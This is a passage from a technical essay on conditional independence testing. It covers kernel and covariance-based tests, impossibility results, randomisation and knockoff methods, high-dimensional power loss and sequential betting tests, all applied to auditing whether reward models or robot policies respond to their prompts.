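$$E\big[k(C,C')\,\text{Cov}(A,B\mid C)\,\text{Cov}(A,B\mid C')\big],$$

where $C'$ is an independent copy of $C$. In the Request example the covariance is 1/2 for long responses and −1/2 for short ones. An exact-match kernel on $C$ compares long responses only with long ones and short only with short, which gives a KCI of 1/8. A constant kernel compares everything with everything and gives zero.

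The generalised covariance measure (GCM), which Shah and Peters (2020), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proposed, is simpler. For single numbers $A$ and $B$, the analyst regresses each on $C$ by any method, multiplies the two residuals of each data point to get $R_i$, and computes

$$T = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\bar{R}}{\text{standard deviation of the } R_i}.$$

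If $A$ and $B$ are conditionally independent and the regressions are accurate enough, $T$ roughly follows a standard normal distribution in large samples. A test at the 5% level therefore rejects conditional independence when $|T|$ exceeds 1.96.

He et al. show that GCM is nearly a special case of KCI. With multiplication kernels for $A$ and $B$ and a constant kernel for $C$, the true KCI is the square of the average product of the residuals. GCM estimates the same average, but keeps its sign and divides it by its standard error. If $A$ and $B$ have several dimensions, GCM takes the largest absolute value among the pairwise statistics, while KCI adds up the squared averages. GCM therefore has the same weakness as KCI with a constant kernel. On the Request data, its $T$ stays centred on zero no matter how many examples the analyst collects. Weighted GCM, a later extension, addresses this by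 adding a weight $w(C)$. Simulations by He et al. suggest that choosing a sensitive kernel on $C$ for KCI can also cause more false alarms.

Testing the residuals for full independence instead, for instance with HSIC, fails in a simple case given by Shah and Peters. Let $A = C \cdot U$ and $B = C \cdot V$, where $C$, $U$ and $V$ are independent standard normal variables. Then $A$ and $B$ are independent given $C$. $C$ does not predict the mean of either, so the residuals are $A$ and $B$ themselves. Both tend to be large in magnitude when $C$ is far from zero, so they are dependent, and a good test of independence would wrongly reject conditional independence. Their covariance is still zero, so GCM remains valid.

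The test now depends on accurate regressions. Shah and Peters require the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors to shrink faster than $1/n$. Suppose both regressions are off by 0.1 at every value of $C$, in the same direction as each other, and the true residuals have a standard deviation of 1. The errors add 0.01 to the average product of the residuals. With 10,000 data points, $\sqrt{n}$ is 100, so $T$ shifts by about 1 and the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 17%. With 40,000 data points and the same regressions, $T$ shifts by about 2 and the rate is about 52%.

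### Why no test works for every distribution

A permutation test of ordinary independence keeps its false-alarm rate at or below the chosen level $\alpha$ for any distribution of independent pairs. Shah and Peters prove that no useful test of conditional independence can offer the same guarantee when $C$ is continuous. If a test has a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$ for every continuous distribution in which $A$ and $B$ are conditionally independent given $C$, then its power is at most $\alpha$ against every continuous distribution in which they are not, whatever the sample size. At a level of 5%, such a test is no more powerful than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time.

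Larger samples do not remove the problem. For some tests, the false-alarm rate under any one conditionally independent distribution approaches the chosen significance level as the sample grows. But if such a test has useful power in large samples, no single sample size brings the false-alarm rate close to that level for all of those distributions.

He and colleagues explain the theorem with an example. Draw $C$, $A'$ and $B'$ independently from a standard normal distribution. Let $C_{30}$ be the thirtieth decimal digit of $C$, and set

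$$A = C_{30} + A', \qquad B = C_{30} + B'.$$

$A$ and $B$ have a correlation of about 0.89 because they share a digit that varies much more than the noise does. The exact value of $C$ determines this digit, and what remains of $A$ and $B$ is independent noise, so $A$ and $B$ are conditionally independent given $C$. But no ordinary regression on $C$ would find the digit, and a computer that stores numbers to the usual 16 or so significant digits would not record it.

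If a random digit independent of $C$ replaces $C_{30}$, $A$ and $B$ become conditionally dependent, but the data look the same. A test that rejects here will also reject in the original case, where rejection is a false alarm.

The proof extends this trick to every dependent distribution. Suppose that one data point has $A = 0.27$ and $C = 0.613482$. Appending the digits of $A$ to $C$ gives 0.61348227, which matches the old value to six decimal places. $A$ can now be read off the new $C$, so it adds no information about $B$ once the new $C$ is known. Doing this to every data point, far enough down the decimal expansion, turns a dependent distribution into a conditionally independent one that produces almost identical samples. Shah and Peters use binary digits and add a little noise to keep the distribution continuous. If the test rejected the original distribution more than 5% of the time,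 it would also reject the altered one more than 5% of the time, which contradicts its validity.

Testing can fail even when no single conditionally independent distribution is close to the dependent one. Shah and Peters describe a dependent distribution that differs from every conditionally independent one by at least 1/24 in the probability of some event. But which event reveals the difference depends on where the digits are hidden, and the analyst does not know where that is.

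In He and colleagues' example, someone who knew that the mean of $A$ given $C$ is $C_{30}$, and likewise for $B$, could subtract it from both variables and find only independent noise. They prove that this holds for KCI in general. If the analyst knows the true conditional means of $A$ and $B$ given $C$, for every transformation that the kernels cover, a test that rejects when

$$\text{KCI}_n > 32\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{n-1}}$$

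has a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$ at any sample size. (This version is for kernels that never exceed 1.) With rich enough kernels, its power approaches 1 against any fixed dependence. For KCI, the impossibility therefore enters only through estimating the conditional means. Knowing them for just one of the two variables is also enough, with a statistic based on the shorter form of Daudin's condition.

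This test is a proof of principle. At the 5% level, it would need almost 200,000 data points to bring its threshold below the 1/8 in the Request example, although shuffling within each response length would detect that dependence with a few dozen.

### When the distribution of the context is known

An analyst who knows the whole distribution of $A$ given $C$ has a better option. *Panning for Gold* introduced the conditional randomisation test, which works like a permutation test but redraws $A$ instead of shuffling it. As *Panning for Gold* (2016) describes the procedure, the analyst:

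1. computes any statistic $T_0$ on the real data;
2. replaces every value of $A$ with a fresh draw from its known distribution given that data point's $C$, leaving $B$ and $C$ alone, and recomputes the statistic;
3. repeats the second step many times and compares $T_0$ with the results.

The p-value formula is the same as for a permutation test, with redraws in place of shuffles. If $A$ and $B$ are conditionally independent, the real values of $A$ are one more draw from the same distribution, so the argument for permutation tests also applies here. In the thirtieth-decimal example, each redraw of $A$ would be the correct digit plus new noise. Its correlation with $B$ would again be about 0.89, so the real correlation would not be unusually large.

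*A Power Analysis of the Conditional Randomization Test and Knockoffs* (2020) describes this approach, known as "model-X", as assuming as much as possible about the inputs and as little as possible about how the outcome depends on them. That is reasonable if the inputs are easy to study and the outcome is not. But in its original form the test can be slow, because a statistic from a fitted model requires refitting the model after every redraw.

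Knockoffs, another method from *Panning for Gold*, avoid the repetition by giving each input one synthetic copy. Watson and Wright (2019), in *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms*, list two requirements. Swapping any set of inputs with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of inputs and knockoffs unchanged, and the knockoffs must carry no information about the outcome that the real inputs lack. A knockoff then serves as a negative control, so the analyst can drop a real input that is no more useful for prediction than its copy. Making the copies is hard because no efficient method works for every distribution.

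*The Holdout Randomization Test* (Tansey, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) describes a test that fits a predictive model only once, on one part of the data, and measures its loss on the rest. The test then repeatedly redraws one input in the held-out data from its distribution given the other inputs, measuring the loss each time. The p-value is based on how many redraws give a loss no higher than the loss on the real data. A bad model reduces the test's power but does not cause false alarms, even if an adversary picks the model.

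Watson and Wright's conditional predictive impact replaces the repeated redraws with one set of knockoffs. For each held-out example, it subtracts the loss with the real input from the loss with the knockoff. The average difference measures effect size, and a paired t-test gives the p-value. If the differences average 0.05 over 400 examples, with a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is 0.02 and $t = 2.5$, for a one-sided p-value of about 0.006.

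In most applications the analyst has to estimate the distribution of the input, so the theorem of Shah and Peters applies again. Bellot and van der Schaar (2019), in *Conditional Independence Testing using Generative Adversarial Networks*, train one neural network to generate values of $A$ given $C$ and another to tell them from real ones. They prove that the test's false-alarm rate exceeds its level by no more than a measure of how well the best possible second network could tell generated values from real ones. This bound makes explicit the assumption that the generator is good, but the analyst still has to show that it holds. Their p-value formula leaves out the "+1", so it can produce p-values of zero.

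### Facts about the data and facts about the model

Tansey and colleagues test whether an input carries extra information about a real outcome, using a model only as a tool. In their main example, the input is a gene and the outcome is a cell's response to a drug. They call interpreting the model itself "a related but different question". If a poor model relies on an input that has no bearing on the outcome, a correct account of the model should flag that input, but a correct test of the data should not.

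For a reward model, the real outcome is the human judgement. An analyst can run the holdout randomization test on preference data with the prompt as the input being tested. The null hypothesis is then that, given the two responses, the prompt carries no further information about which one people preferred. If the reward model ignores the prompt, redrawing the prompt never changes the model's loss, so every comparison is a tie and $p = 1$. A small p-value therefore implies that the model uses the prompt. A large p-value can mean that the model ignores the prompt, that it uses the prompt badly, or that the prompt did not matter to the people who judged those responses.

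An audit has to replace the human judgement with the model's own output. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2019), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, point out that ordinary tests of conditional independence are then no longer meaningful, because any change to a neural network's input alters its output at least slightly. They instead test the null hypothesis that the model's output on a real input is no more extreme than its outputs when plausible, uninformative alternatives replace part of that input.

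An auditor could use the interpretability randomization test to check a reward model one response pair at a time. The auditor computes the gap between the two responses' scores under the real prompt, then under, say, 99 alternative prompts. If no alternative produces a gap as large as the real prompt does, $p = 1/100$. The result depends on how the auditor chose the alternatives, because the same gap might not be unusual compared with those from a different set of prompts.

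Burns and colleagues also have a version that needs less computation because it uses only one alternative per test. To audit many response pairs, an auditor would subtract the gap under the alternative prompt from the gap under the real one. If the real prompt were interchangeable with the alternative, the difference would be as likely to be negative as positive. The auditor can therefore use the number of large negative differences to estimate how many of the large positive ones are due to chance. Suppose 40 pairs have differences above some threshold and 3 have equally large differences in the other direction. The estimated share of false discoveries among the 40 is $(3+1)/40$, or 10%. The auditor picks the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate within the limit, and the guarantee requires the differences to be independent.

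Raskutti and colleagues warn against benchmarking methods against one another unless they target the same notion of irrelevance. This warning applies to the holdout test and the interpretability test, which use almost the same algorithm, but an auditor could correctly get opposite answers from them about the same prompt.

### When every response has only one prompt

If each response appears with only one prompt, we cannot tell from logged preference data whether a model uses its prompts. Let $A$ be the prompt, $B$ the score and $C$ the response. Because $C$ determines $A$, every residual of $A$ given $C$ is zero, and so is every product in Daudin's condition. Prompt and score are therefore conditionally independent given the response for any deterministic model.

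For a deterministic model, the null hypothesis of conditional independence between score and prompt is true by construction if each response has only one prompt. If a response occurs with several prompts, Burns and colleagues' argument implies that the null is almost certainly false, because the slightest change in score violates it. An exact test is therefore never informative about how well the model uses its prompts.

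He et al. doubt that dependence hidden far down a decimal expansion explains why tests fail in practice. But something similar happens naturally with prompts and responses. A reader can almost work out the question from an answer that begins "The capital of Australia is Canberra."

Running the tests on logged data would still produce results that look meaningful. Regressions on the response would not recover the prompts or the scores perfectly, so both would leave residuals. Even if the reward model ignores prompts, both sets of residuals are functions of the response and may well be correlated. KCI or GCM could then reject, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the model uses its prompts. The conditional randomisation test would never reject, even if the model does use its prompts, because only one prompt is possible given the response, so every redraw returns the real prompt and $p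 = 1$.

Conditioning on a summary of the response, such as its length, makes the problem less extreme but brings back false dependence. Suppose a model rewards polite responses and ignores prompts, and polite prompts tend to get polite responses. Among responses of the same length, the score will still depend statistically on the prompt. Some responses, such as "I can't help with that", occur with many prompts, and logged data can show whether their scores vary with the prompt. But those responses are unusual, and a model might handle them differently.

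An auditor who can query the model can create the missing combinations. Suppose the auditor has 200 pairs, each with a long and a short response to the same question. For each pair, the auditor flips a coin to decide whether the prompt asks for a detailed or a brief answer, then records how much higher the long response scores than the short one. The statistic is the average gap under requests for detail minus the average gap under requests for brevity. To get a p-value, the auditor repeatedly relabels the same 200 gaps with new coin flips and recomputes the statistic each time.

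This is a conditional randomisation test whose assumption holds by design. Each request has probability 1/2 whatever the responses contain, including anything the auditor has overlooked. Shah and Peters's theorem does not apply, because it concerns tests that must be valid however $A$ depends on $C$, and here the auditor has fixed that relationship.

Querying a reward model takes little compute, so the auditor can do better by scoring every pair under both requests, which removes differences between pairs from the comparison. The coin flips are more useful for a robot policy, because each trial takes time and can follow only one instruction, and the robot may behave differently on the next trial even under the same instruction.

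### The objection that swapped inputs are unnatural

Randomising contexts creates combinations that would not normally occur. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, argue that this makes permutation misleading for flexible models. If a medical dataset records sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column produces records of pregnant men. The training data contain no such cases, so the model must extrapolate. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, with retired children as another example.

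Hooker and Mentch demonstrate the problem in simulations with a known true function. The outcome is a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise. The first five inputs each have a weight of 1. The first two have a correlation parameter of 0.9, and the other inputs are independent. They trained models on 2,000 data points, then measured each input's importance by how much shuffling it increased the error. In random forests and neural networks, the two correlated inputs ranked above the other three with the same weight, and often above an input with a weight of 1.2. Linear models kept the right order because they extrapolate correctly when the true relationship is linear.

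In a second simulation, the outcome depended on only one of two correlated inputs. Within the range of the training data, a random forest's predictions correctly followed that input, but they followed both inputs in the regions without training data, where one input was high and the other low. Shuffling moved many points into those regions and made the irrelevant input look important.

Similarly, a reward model may give an odd score to a pasta recipe paired with a question about Australian capitals simply because it never trained on such a pair. A large change in score would then be weak evidence that the model uses prompts properly when the response is on topic.

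When the goal is to explain the model itself, however, Janzing and colleagues' argument for setting inputs deliberately supports the opposite conclusion. The random forest in the second simulation does use the irrelevant input in the corners, so the shuffled data describe the forest correctly, even though they describe the outcome incorrectly. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion using a model that predicts loan defaults. The researchers ranked each applicant's features by their influence on the prediction, once by intervening on the features and once by conditioning on the others. Changing the features ranked highest by intervention lowered the predicted risk of default much more than changing those ranked highest by conditioning.

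I think that reply is right about functional dependence, which is a property of the model alone, but it doesn't settle which dependence an auditor should care about. An off-topic response is a realistic input, because a chatbot in training can produce one and the reward model has to score it low. But a model could pass that test by checking for shared words and still ignore whether the prompt asked for a brief answer.

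The usual remedy is to draw the replacement value from the input's distribution given the other inputs. Hooker and Mentch recommend this, along with retraining the model without the input, which tests the training procedure more than any one trained model. But they show that, for a linear model, conditional draws make an input's measured importance proportional to the variance that remains once the other inputs are known. If two normally distributed inputs have a correlation of 0.9, the remaining variance is 19% of the original, so each input appears about a fifth as important as under free shuffling, although the model has not changed. As the correlation approaches 1, the measured importance approaches zero.

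Borgonovo and colleagues describe an index equal to half the average squared change in a model's output when an input is redrawn. If the input can be redrawn freely, the index is zero only if the model does not depend on that input. With one prompt per response, however, the index is exactly zero. The toy example's obedient data, in which every response had the requested length, show how this affects an audit. The Length rule rewards long responses, the Request rule rewards the requested length, and the Courtesy rule rewards long responses if the prompt includes "please" and short ones otherwise.

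| Rule | Index when the new prompt comes from any example | Index when it comes from an example with the same response length |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0 | 0 |
| Request | 1/4 | 0 |
| Courtesy | 1/4 | 1/4 |

With conditional draws, the rule that uses the prompt correctly appears to ignore it, while the rule that depends on an irrelevant word gets the same index as before. Removing every unnatural combination also removes the mismatches needed to tell whether the model uses the request.

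The auditor therefore needs alternatives that are plausible but not limited to prompts that could have produced the response. For numerical inputs, Borgonovo and colleagues convert each variable to a normal scale according to its rank, regress it on the others, shuffle the residuals and convert back, which keeps the new points close to the old ones. Text and images need generative models. Burns and colleagues tested an image classifier on a photograph of two impala by replacing one animal at a time with generated content. The classifier's confidence in "impala" dropped sharply when they replaced the animal on the right but barely changed when they replaced the one on the left. LIME, a popular explanation method, had highlighted the animal on the left.

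The smallest useful change to a prompt is often to a single requirement, such as the requested length, language or format. The responses stay on topic, and the auditor knows which way the preference should move. Swapping in a different question on the same topic is a larger change, and swapping in one from an unrelated topic is larger still. Reporting results separately for each kind of change is more informative than pooling them, since a model's scores may change a lot when the topic changes but barely move when a requirement does.

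If people wrote the original prompts and a language model wrote the alternatives, the reward model may respond to the difference in style. The auditor can avoid this by having the same language model rewrite the original prompts too, and comparing the scores under the rewritten versions.

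## Power and false alarms in high dimensions

A kernel test on prompts requires a measure of how similar any two prompts are. Auditors usually compute it from embeddings, which are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a neural network produces for each text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Image tests often work the same way. A permutation test of ordinary independence keeps its false-alarm rate at or below the chosen level however long the lists are, but it can lose most of its power when they are long. Tests of conditional independence can lose power too, and they can also raise far too many false alarms.

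### Why power falls

Suppose 100 measurements each have $d$ independent coordinates with variance 1. The true mean is 0.4 in the first coordinate and zero in the others. A simple test squares the average of each coordinate, adds up the squares and compares the total with what chance would produce. At the 5% level, its power is 98% with one coordinate, 79% with 10 and 10% with 1,000. Power falls because the extra coordinates add noise but no signal, and the test gives all coordinates equal weight.

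Reddi and colleagues argue that kernel and distance tests have a similar weakness, contrary to a common belief that they work well in high dimensions. That belief rests partly on a theorem that the error in estimating the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two distributions shrinks as the samples grow, at a rate that doesn't depend on the dimension. But a precise estimate is of little help if the true MMD is very close to zero.

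Simulations had added to the confusion, because their results depend on how the two distributions change as the dimension grows. For example, two normal distributions might have means that differ by 1 in one dimension. When adding dimensions, the experimenter can keep the difference in the first coordinate only, or make the means differ by 1 in every coordinate. Gretton and colleagues had done both in different papers. Power fell quickly when the means differed in only one coordinate. It fell very slowly when they differed in all of them, because each new coordinate added evidence as well as noise.

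Reddi and colleagues call a comparison fair if the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions stays constant as the dimension grows. This divergence is the average log ratio of the first distribution's density to the second's, over draws from the first, and it helps determine how hard the distributions are to tell apart by any method. For normal distributions with variance $\sigma^2$ in every coordinate and means that differ by a vector $\Delta$, it equals $\|\Delta\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$. With $\sigma = 1$, the divergence is 1/2 in every dimension if the means differ by 1 in only the first coordinate, but $d/2$ if they differ by 1 in all $d$ coordinates. For tests of independence, a fair comparison keeps the mutual information constant.

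Power fell with dimension against fair alternatives in all four of their simulated settings. Three of these used the MMD, and power fell at every kernel width they tried. The fourth tested distance correlation on normal vectors with a fixed number of non-zero covariances, either four or eight.

For normal distributions with different means, they also derived what happens to the MMD itself. With the kernel $\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/2\gamma^2)$,

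$$\text{MMD}^2 \approx \frac{\|\Delta\|^2}{\gamma^2\,(1+2\sigma^2/\gamma^2)^{d/2+1}}.$$

The table applies this formula with $\sigma = 1$ and $\|\Delta\| = 1$.

| Kernel width $\gamma$ | Squared MMD, $d = 10$ | Squared MMD, $d = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0014 | $5 \times 10^{-25}$ |
| $\sqrt{d}$ | 0.033 | 0.0036 |
| $d$ | 0.0089 | 0.0001 |

The median rule sets the width to the median distance between data points, which here grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. This rule gives the slowest possible decline, roughly as $1/d$, which is consistent with its high power in the simulations with normal distributions. With a fixed width of 1, points in 100 dimensions are so far apart that the kernel treats every pair as completely dissimilar.

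For Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails, and a kernel of matching shape, the MMD shrinks exponentially in a power of $d$ under the median rule, but only at a rate of about $1/d$ when the kernel width is proportional to $d$. An auditor rarely knows which case a set of embeddings resembles. A small MMD also doesn't prove low power, because the noise in its estimate can shrink too. The evidence that power declines polynomially in $d$ therefore comes mainly from the simulations, and Reddi and colleagues say they have not completely settled the question.

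### Dependence that distances stop detecting

*A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (Chakraborty and Zhang, 2019) describes a more serious failure, which Zhu and colleagues proved in 2018. If the dimensions of two vectors grow while the sample size stays fixed, the sample distance covariance measures only linear dependence between their individual coordinates. A test based on distance correlation then has trivial power when the coordinates are uncorrelated but nonlinearly dependent, so it rejects no more often than it would under independence. The same limitation applies to HSIC.

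Distance correlation can detect the relationship $Y = X^2$ when $X$ and $Y$ are single numbers. In a high-dimensional version, $X$ has 1,000 independent standard normal coordinates, and each coordinate of $Y$ is the square of the matching coordinate of $X$. The distance between two random values of $X$ averages 1.1 in one dimension, with a standard deviation of 0.85. In 1,000 dimensions it averages about 45, with a standard deviation of about 1. Over such a narrow range, distance is almost linear in squared distance. Distance covariance computed from squared distances detects only linear relationships.

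Two-sample tests have a similar problem. Chakraborty and Zhang show that in high dimensions the energy distance, a distance-based relative of the MMD, detects only differences in means and in total variance. If an instruction changed only which of a robot's many joints moved together, a test based on energy distance could miss the change. Chakraborty and Zhang propose distances that preserve nonlinear dependence between groups of coordinates and whose computation grows linearly with the dimension.

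With a fixed number of data points, the ordinary sample distance correlation approaches 1 as the dimension grows, even for independent vectors, so a large value does not necessarily indicate dependence. A corrected version removes this bias, but it had no more power than the ordinary version in Reddi and colleagues' simulation.

These results probably overstate the difficulty for real embeddings. The coordinates of an embedding usually carry overlapping information, so distances between texts vary more than they would with 1,000 independent coordinates. The size of this effect depends on the embedding and the prompts, and an auditor can check it by plotting the distances.

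### How the choice of kernel can cause false alarms

Conditional tests have to cope with regression errors too. He and colleagues studied these with a conditioning variable $C$ of just one dimension, drawn from a standard normal distribution. They set

$$A = \cos C + 0.1\,r_A, \qquad B = e^C + 0.1\,r_B,$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are standard normal noise whose correlation at each value of $C$ is $\sin(\beta C)$. Positive correlations at some values of $C$ cancel negative ones at others, so the average residual covariance is zero and the generalised covariance measure (GCM) has nothing to detect.

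The kernel-based statistic KCI can detect the dependence if the kernel on $C$ has a suitable width $\ell$. If the regressions are perfect, the true value is

$$\text{KCI} = \frac{0.1^4}{2}\,e^{-\beta^2}\sqrt{\frac{\ell^2}{\ell^2+2}}\,\Big(e^{2\beta^2/(\ell^2+2)}-1\Big).$$

For $\beta = 3$, the KCI is about 5 times as large with a kernel width of 0.3 as with a width of 1, and about 300 times as large as with a width of 3. Wide kernels average over regions where the correlation has opposite signs, while very narrow ones leave almost no pairs of points close enough to contribute.

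Earlier implementations reused the regression kernel for this step. He et al. give the example of two machine parts that follow slow trends in vibration data but influence each other only through fast resonances. A kernel wide enough to predict the trends would blur the resonances. He et al. instead choose the width that maximises the estimated KCI divided by its estimated standard deviation, which approximately maximises power. In simulations with $\beta = 3$, standard KCI often missed the dependence, but KCI with the chosen width rarely did.

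When $A$ and $B$ were conditionally independent, the false-alarm rate rose sharply over a range of widths if the regressions were fitted on 200 data points and the test was run on another 200. With 1,000 points for the regressions and 200 for the test, the rate stayed under control at every width.

In another experiment, $C$ had three dimensions, and He and colleagues again used 200 points for the regressions and chose the kernel for power. At a nominal level of 0.05, the false-alarm rate was 0.21 when $A$ and $B$ depended on the same coordinate of $C$. It was 0.10 when they depended on different coordinates, which makes the errors of the two regressions less related. Each rate comes from 100 runs, so the standard errors are about 0.04 and 0.03, and the evidence that the true rate exceeds 0.05 is weaker for different coordinates. The test always detected real dependence when the coordinate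 was shared, but missed it in 8% of runs when the coordinates differed.

A more sensitive kernel can cause more false alarms. Suppose, for example, that the true residuals are independent with a standard deviation of 1. The regression for $A$ is off by 0.3 everywhere, while the one for $B$ is off by 0.3 when $C$ is positive and by −0.3 when it is negative. The product of the errors averages zero, so GCM keeps its 5% false-alarm rate. Weighting the product by +1 when $C$ is positive and by −1 when it is negative raises the average to 0.09. With 400 test points, the weighted test gives a false alarm about 38% of the time.

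A search for the most powerful kernel favours such weights, because regression errors affect the statistic in the same way as real dependence. This would be harmless in an unconditional test, because the analyst could choose the kernel on one half of the data and run a permutation test on the other. A conditional test usually has no such permutations, so its threshold comes from an approximation that ignores the regression errors.

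Splitting the data stops the kernel from fitting noise in the points used to choose it. It does not remove the regression errors, which are fixed functions of $C$ once the regressions are fitted. In the example, the best weight chosen on one half of the data also gives a product of 0.09 on the other half. With 1,600 test points and the same regressions, the false-alarm rate is about 91%.

### Learned embeddings for images

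One response is to compress the input before testing. In *Deep Nonparametric Conditional Independence Tests for Images*, Simnacher, Xu and colleagues (2024) convert each image into a list of features and then apply an existing conditional independence test. They prove that the conversion introduces no dependence if the feature extractor is learned from separate data, or from the images and the conditioning variables without the outcome. A valid test on the features is then also a valid test on the images. Power has no such guarantee, because the features may omit whatever the outcome depends on.

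The simulations used brain scans of 256 × 256 × 256 points from the UK Biobank, a large health database. They generated an artificial outcome from 1 to 15 conditioning variables, such as age and head size, and, in half of the scenarios, also from 139 features of the scan. Sample sizes ran from 145 to 10,000, with 200 repetitions each. The tests used either those same 139 features, a noisy copy of them, 165 features from related software, or 256 features from a neural network trained on other scans.

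No test did well in every setting. RCoT, a fast approximation to KCI, had the best combination of power and false-alarm control above 1,100 scans, but raised too many false alarms in smaller samples. A nearest-neighbour test controlled false alarms and had similar power when it used the related software's features, but its power fell almost to the false-alarm rate with the neural network's features. It took about 37 minutes per run at 1,100 scans, so Simnacher and colleagues did not use it on larger samples. A test that compares prediction accuracy with and without the scan rarely raised false alarms but had low power in every setting.

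When the conditioning variables had nonlinear effects, the standard linear test, which researchers often use for this kind of question, raised more false alarms as the sample grew because it adjusted for those variables only linearly. The artificial outcomes depended on features that one embedding supplied exactly and another approximated, so the results may overstate how well the methods would work in practice.

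The theorem covers compression of the input being tested, such as the prompt, but not of the response that the auditor conditions on. Compressing that response can create false dependence, just as conditioning on response length can.

### Generative networks and tests that learn from simulated data

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Conditional Mean Independence Using Generative Neural Networks*, keep the inputs and improve the estimates. One neural network generates values of the tested input given the conditioning variable, and another predicts the outcome from the same variable. As with GCM, only the product of the two estimates' errors needs to be small.

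The test detects only changes in the average outcome, so it would miss an input that changed only the spread. This limitation doesn't matter for a deterministic reward model if the test conditions on the full response. The prompt and response together determine the score, so the score equals its average given both, and any prompt dependence in the score must also appear in that average.

Zhang and colleagues simulated a linear relationship in which the tested input and the conditioning variable each had 25 dimensions. The dependence was spread over two coordinates of the tested input. They compared their test with an ideal version that used the true conditional averages, running 500 repetitions at a nominal level of 5%.

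| Sample size | False alarms | Power | Power with true averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.8% | 36.0% | 88.4% |
| 400 | 7.0% | 98.6% | 100% |
| 800 | 5.4% | 100% | 100% |

At 200 data points, estimating the averages reduced power by more than half. The loss in practice may differ, because the power figures use thresholds adjusted to give exactly 5% false alarms, and an analyst cannot make that adjustment without knowing the truth. The false-alarm rate of some competing tests grew with the sample size, reaching 21% at 800 points in one case, while others produced no false alarms. A competing test was sometimes more powerful than the new one. When the outcome depended on the square of a combination of five coordinates, the new test detected the dependence 19.2% of the time with 200 points, compared with 74.6% for the best competitor.

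They also asked which parts of a face carry information about age that the rest of the photograph lacks. Covering the eyes or the whole face gave median p-values below 0.05, but covering the nose, the mouth or a corner of the picture did not. He and colleagues repeated the test with the same network trained from scratch instead of pretrained on a large image collection. This version predicted age less accurately, and the p-values fell for every region. An auditor could therefore find dependence by using a less accurate regression.

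Duong, Hoang and Nguyen (2025), in *Amortized Conditional Independence Testing*, train a neural network to test for conditional independence. Their system, ACID, takes a whole dataset and outputs a score for how likely it is to contain conditional dependence. They train it on an unlimited supply of simulated datasets for which the right answer is known. To get a p-value, they compare its score for a new dataset with a curve fitted to its scores for conditionally independent training datasets. The method is "amortized" because the heavy computation happens once, during training, and each later test takes little computation.

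ACID was trained on datasets of 50 or 200 points with up to 20 conditioning dimensions. On new datasets of 300 points, it missed dependence less often than three existing tests at every number of conditioning dimensions up to 100, with comparable false-alarm rates. On real measurements of proteins in cells, after brief further training, its area under the ROC curve was 78%, against 74% for KCI. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen dependent case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen independent one. ACID took under a second per test, compared with 10 seconds for KCI.

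However, a good ranking does not guarantee the right false-alarm rate. In the most strongly nonlinear simulations, ACID produced false alarms on about 20% of conditionally independent datasets, even though it had trained on data of that kind. Its p-values are trustworthy only if the simulated datasets resemble the real one, and nobody has shown that they do for prompts and reward scores. The two tested variables in these experiments were single numbers, so an auditor would still have to summarise the prompt as a single number.

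### Stopping early

An auditor may want to stop as soon as the evidence is clear, especially if each trial is slow. Doing that with an ordinary test raises the false-alarm rate. If the auditor tests all the data so far after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, the chance of a false alarm is about 19%.

Testing by betting avoids this. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and, before each batch $t$, stakes a fraction $\lambda_t$ of it on a payoff $f_t$:

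$$W_t = W_{t-1}(1 + \lambda_t f_t).$$

The payoff must never be below −1, and its average must be at most zero under the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, no betting strategy can make money on average, and Ville's inequality, from 1939, implies that the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore reject at the 5% level whenever the money reaches 20 units, however many times they have checked the results.

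Suppose a coin flip decides whether a robot hears "pick up the red block" or "pick up the blue block", and an observer who sees only the movement guesses which instruction it heard. The auditor stakes half of the current money on each guess, so the money is multiplied by 1.5 if the guess is right and by 0.5 if it is wrong. If the robot ignores the instruction, each guess is right with probability 1/2. Eight right guesses in a row would raise the money from 1 to 25.6 and end the audit. If the guesses are right 90% of the time, the audit typically needs about ten trials.

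Without coin flips, it is harder to know how a test behaves under the null hypothesis. Earlier sequential tests of conditional independence required the exact distribution of $A$ given $C$. If the auditor estimates it instead, even a small error can lead the test to reject a true null hypothesis as data accumulate. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (He and Sutherland, 2026) presents a test that tolerates such errors better.

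Their payoff compares each new batch with earlier data using KCI and divides the result by the typical size of KCI in the earlier data, so the money grows at a useful rate even when the dependence is weak. They then subtract an amount meant to keep the average payoff at or below zero under the null, and they prevent any payoff from falling below −1. They use each batch first to run the test, then to set the subtracted amount, and finally to improve the regressions.

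On high-dimensional simulations and tests of fairness, He and Sutherland report high power and far fewer excess false alarms than earlier sequential methods. The exact guarantee applies only to an ideal version of the test, because in practice they approximate the null distribution with a normal one. In 2026, Waudby-Smith and colleagues proved a sequential counterpart of Shah and Peters' impossibility theorem. An auditor who assigns prompts or instructions by coin flip can use the simpler betting test.

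### Auditing a reward model with long inputs

A reward model's score is a single number, so the difficulty is in representing the prompt and the response. Suppose an auditor computes HSIC between 200 prompt embeddings and the corresponding score gaps, and gets p = 0.4. This doesn't show that the model ignores context, because it may still respond to a requirement, such as the requested length, that affects only a small part of the embedding, while differences in topic account for most of the distances between prompts.

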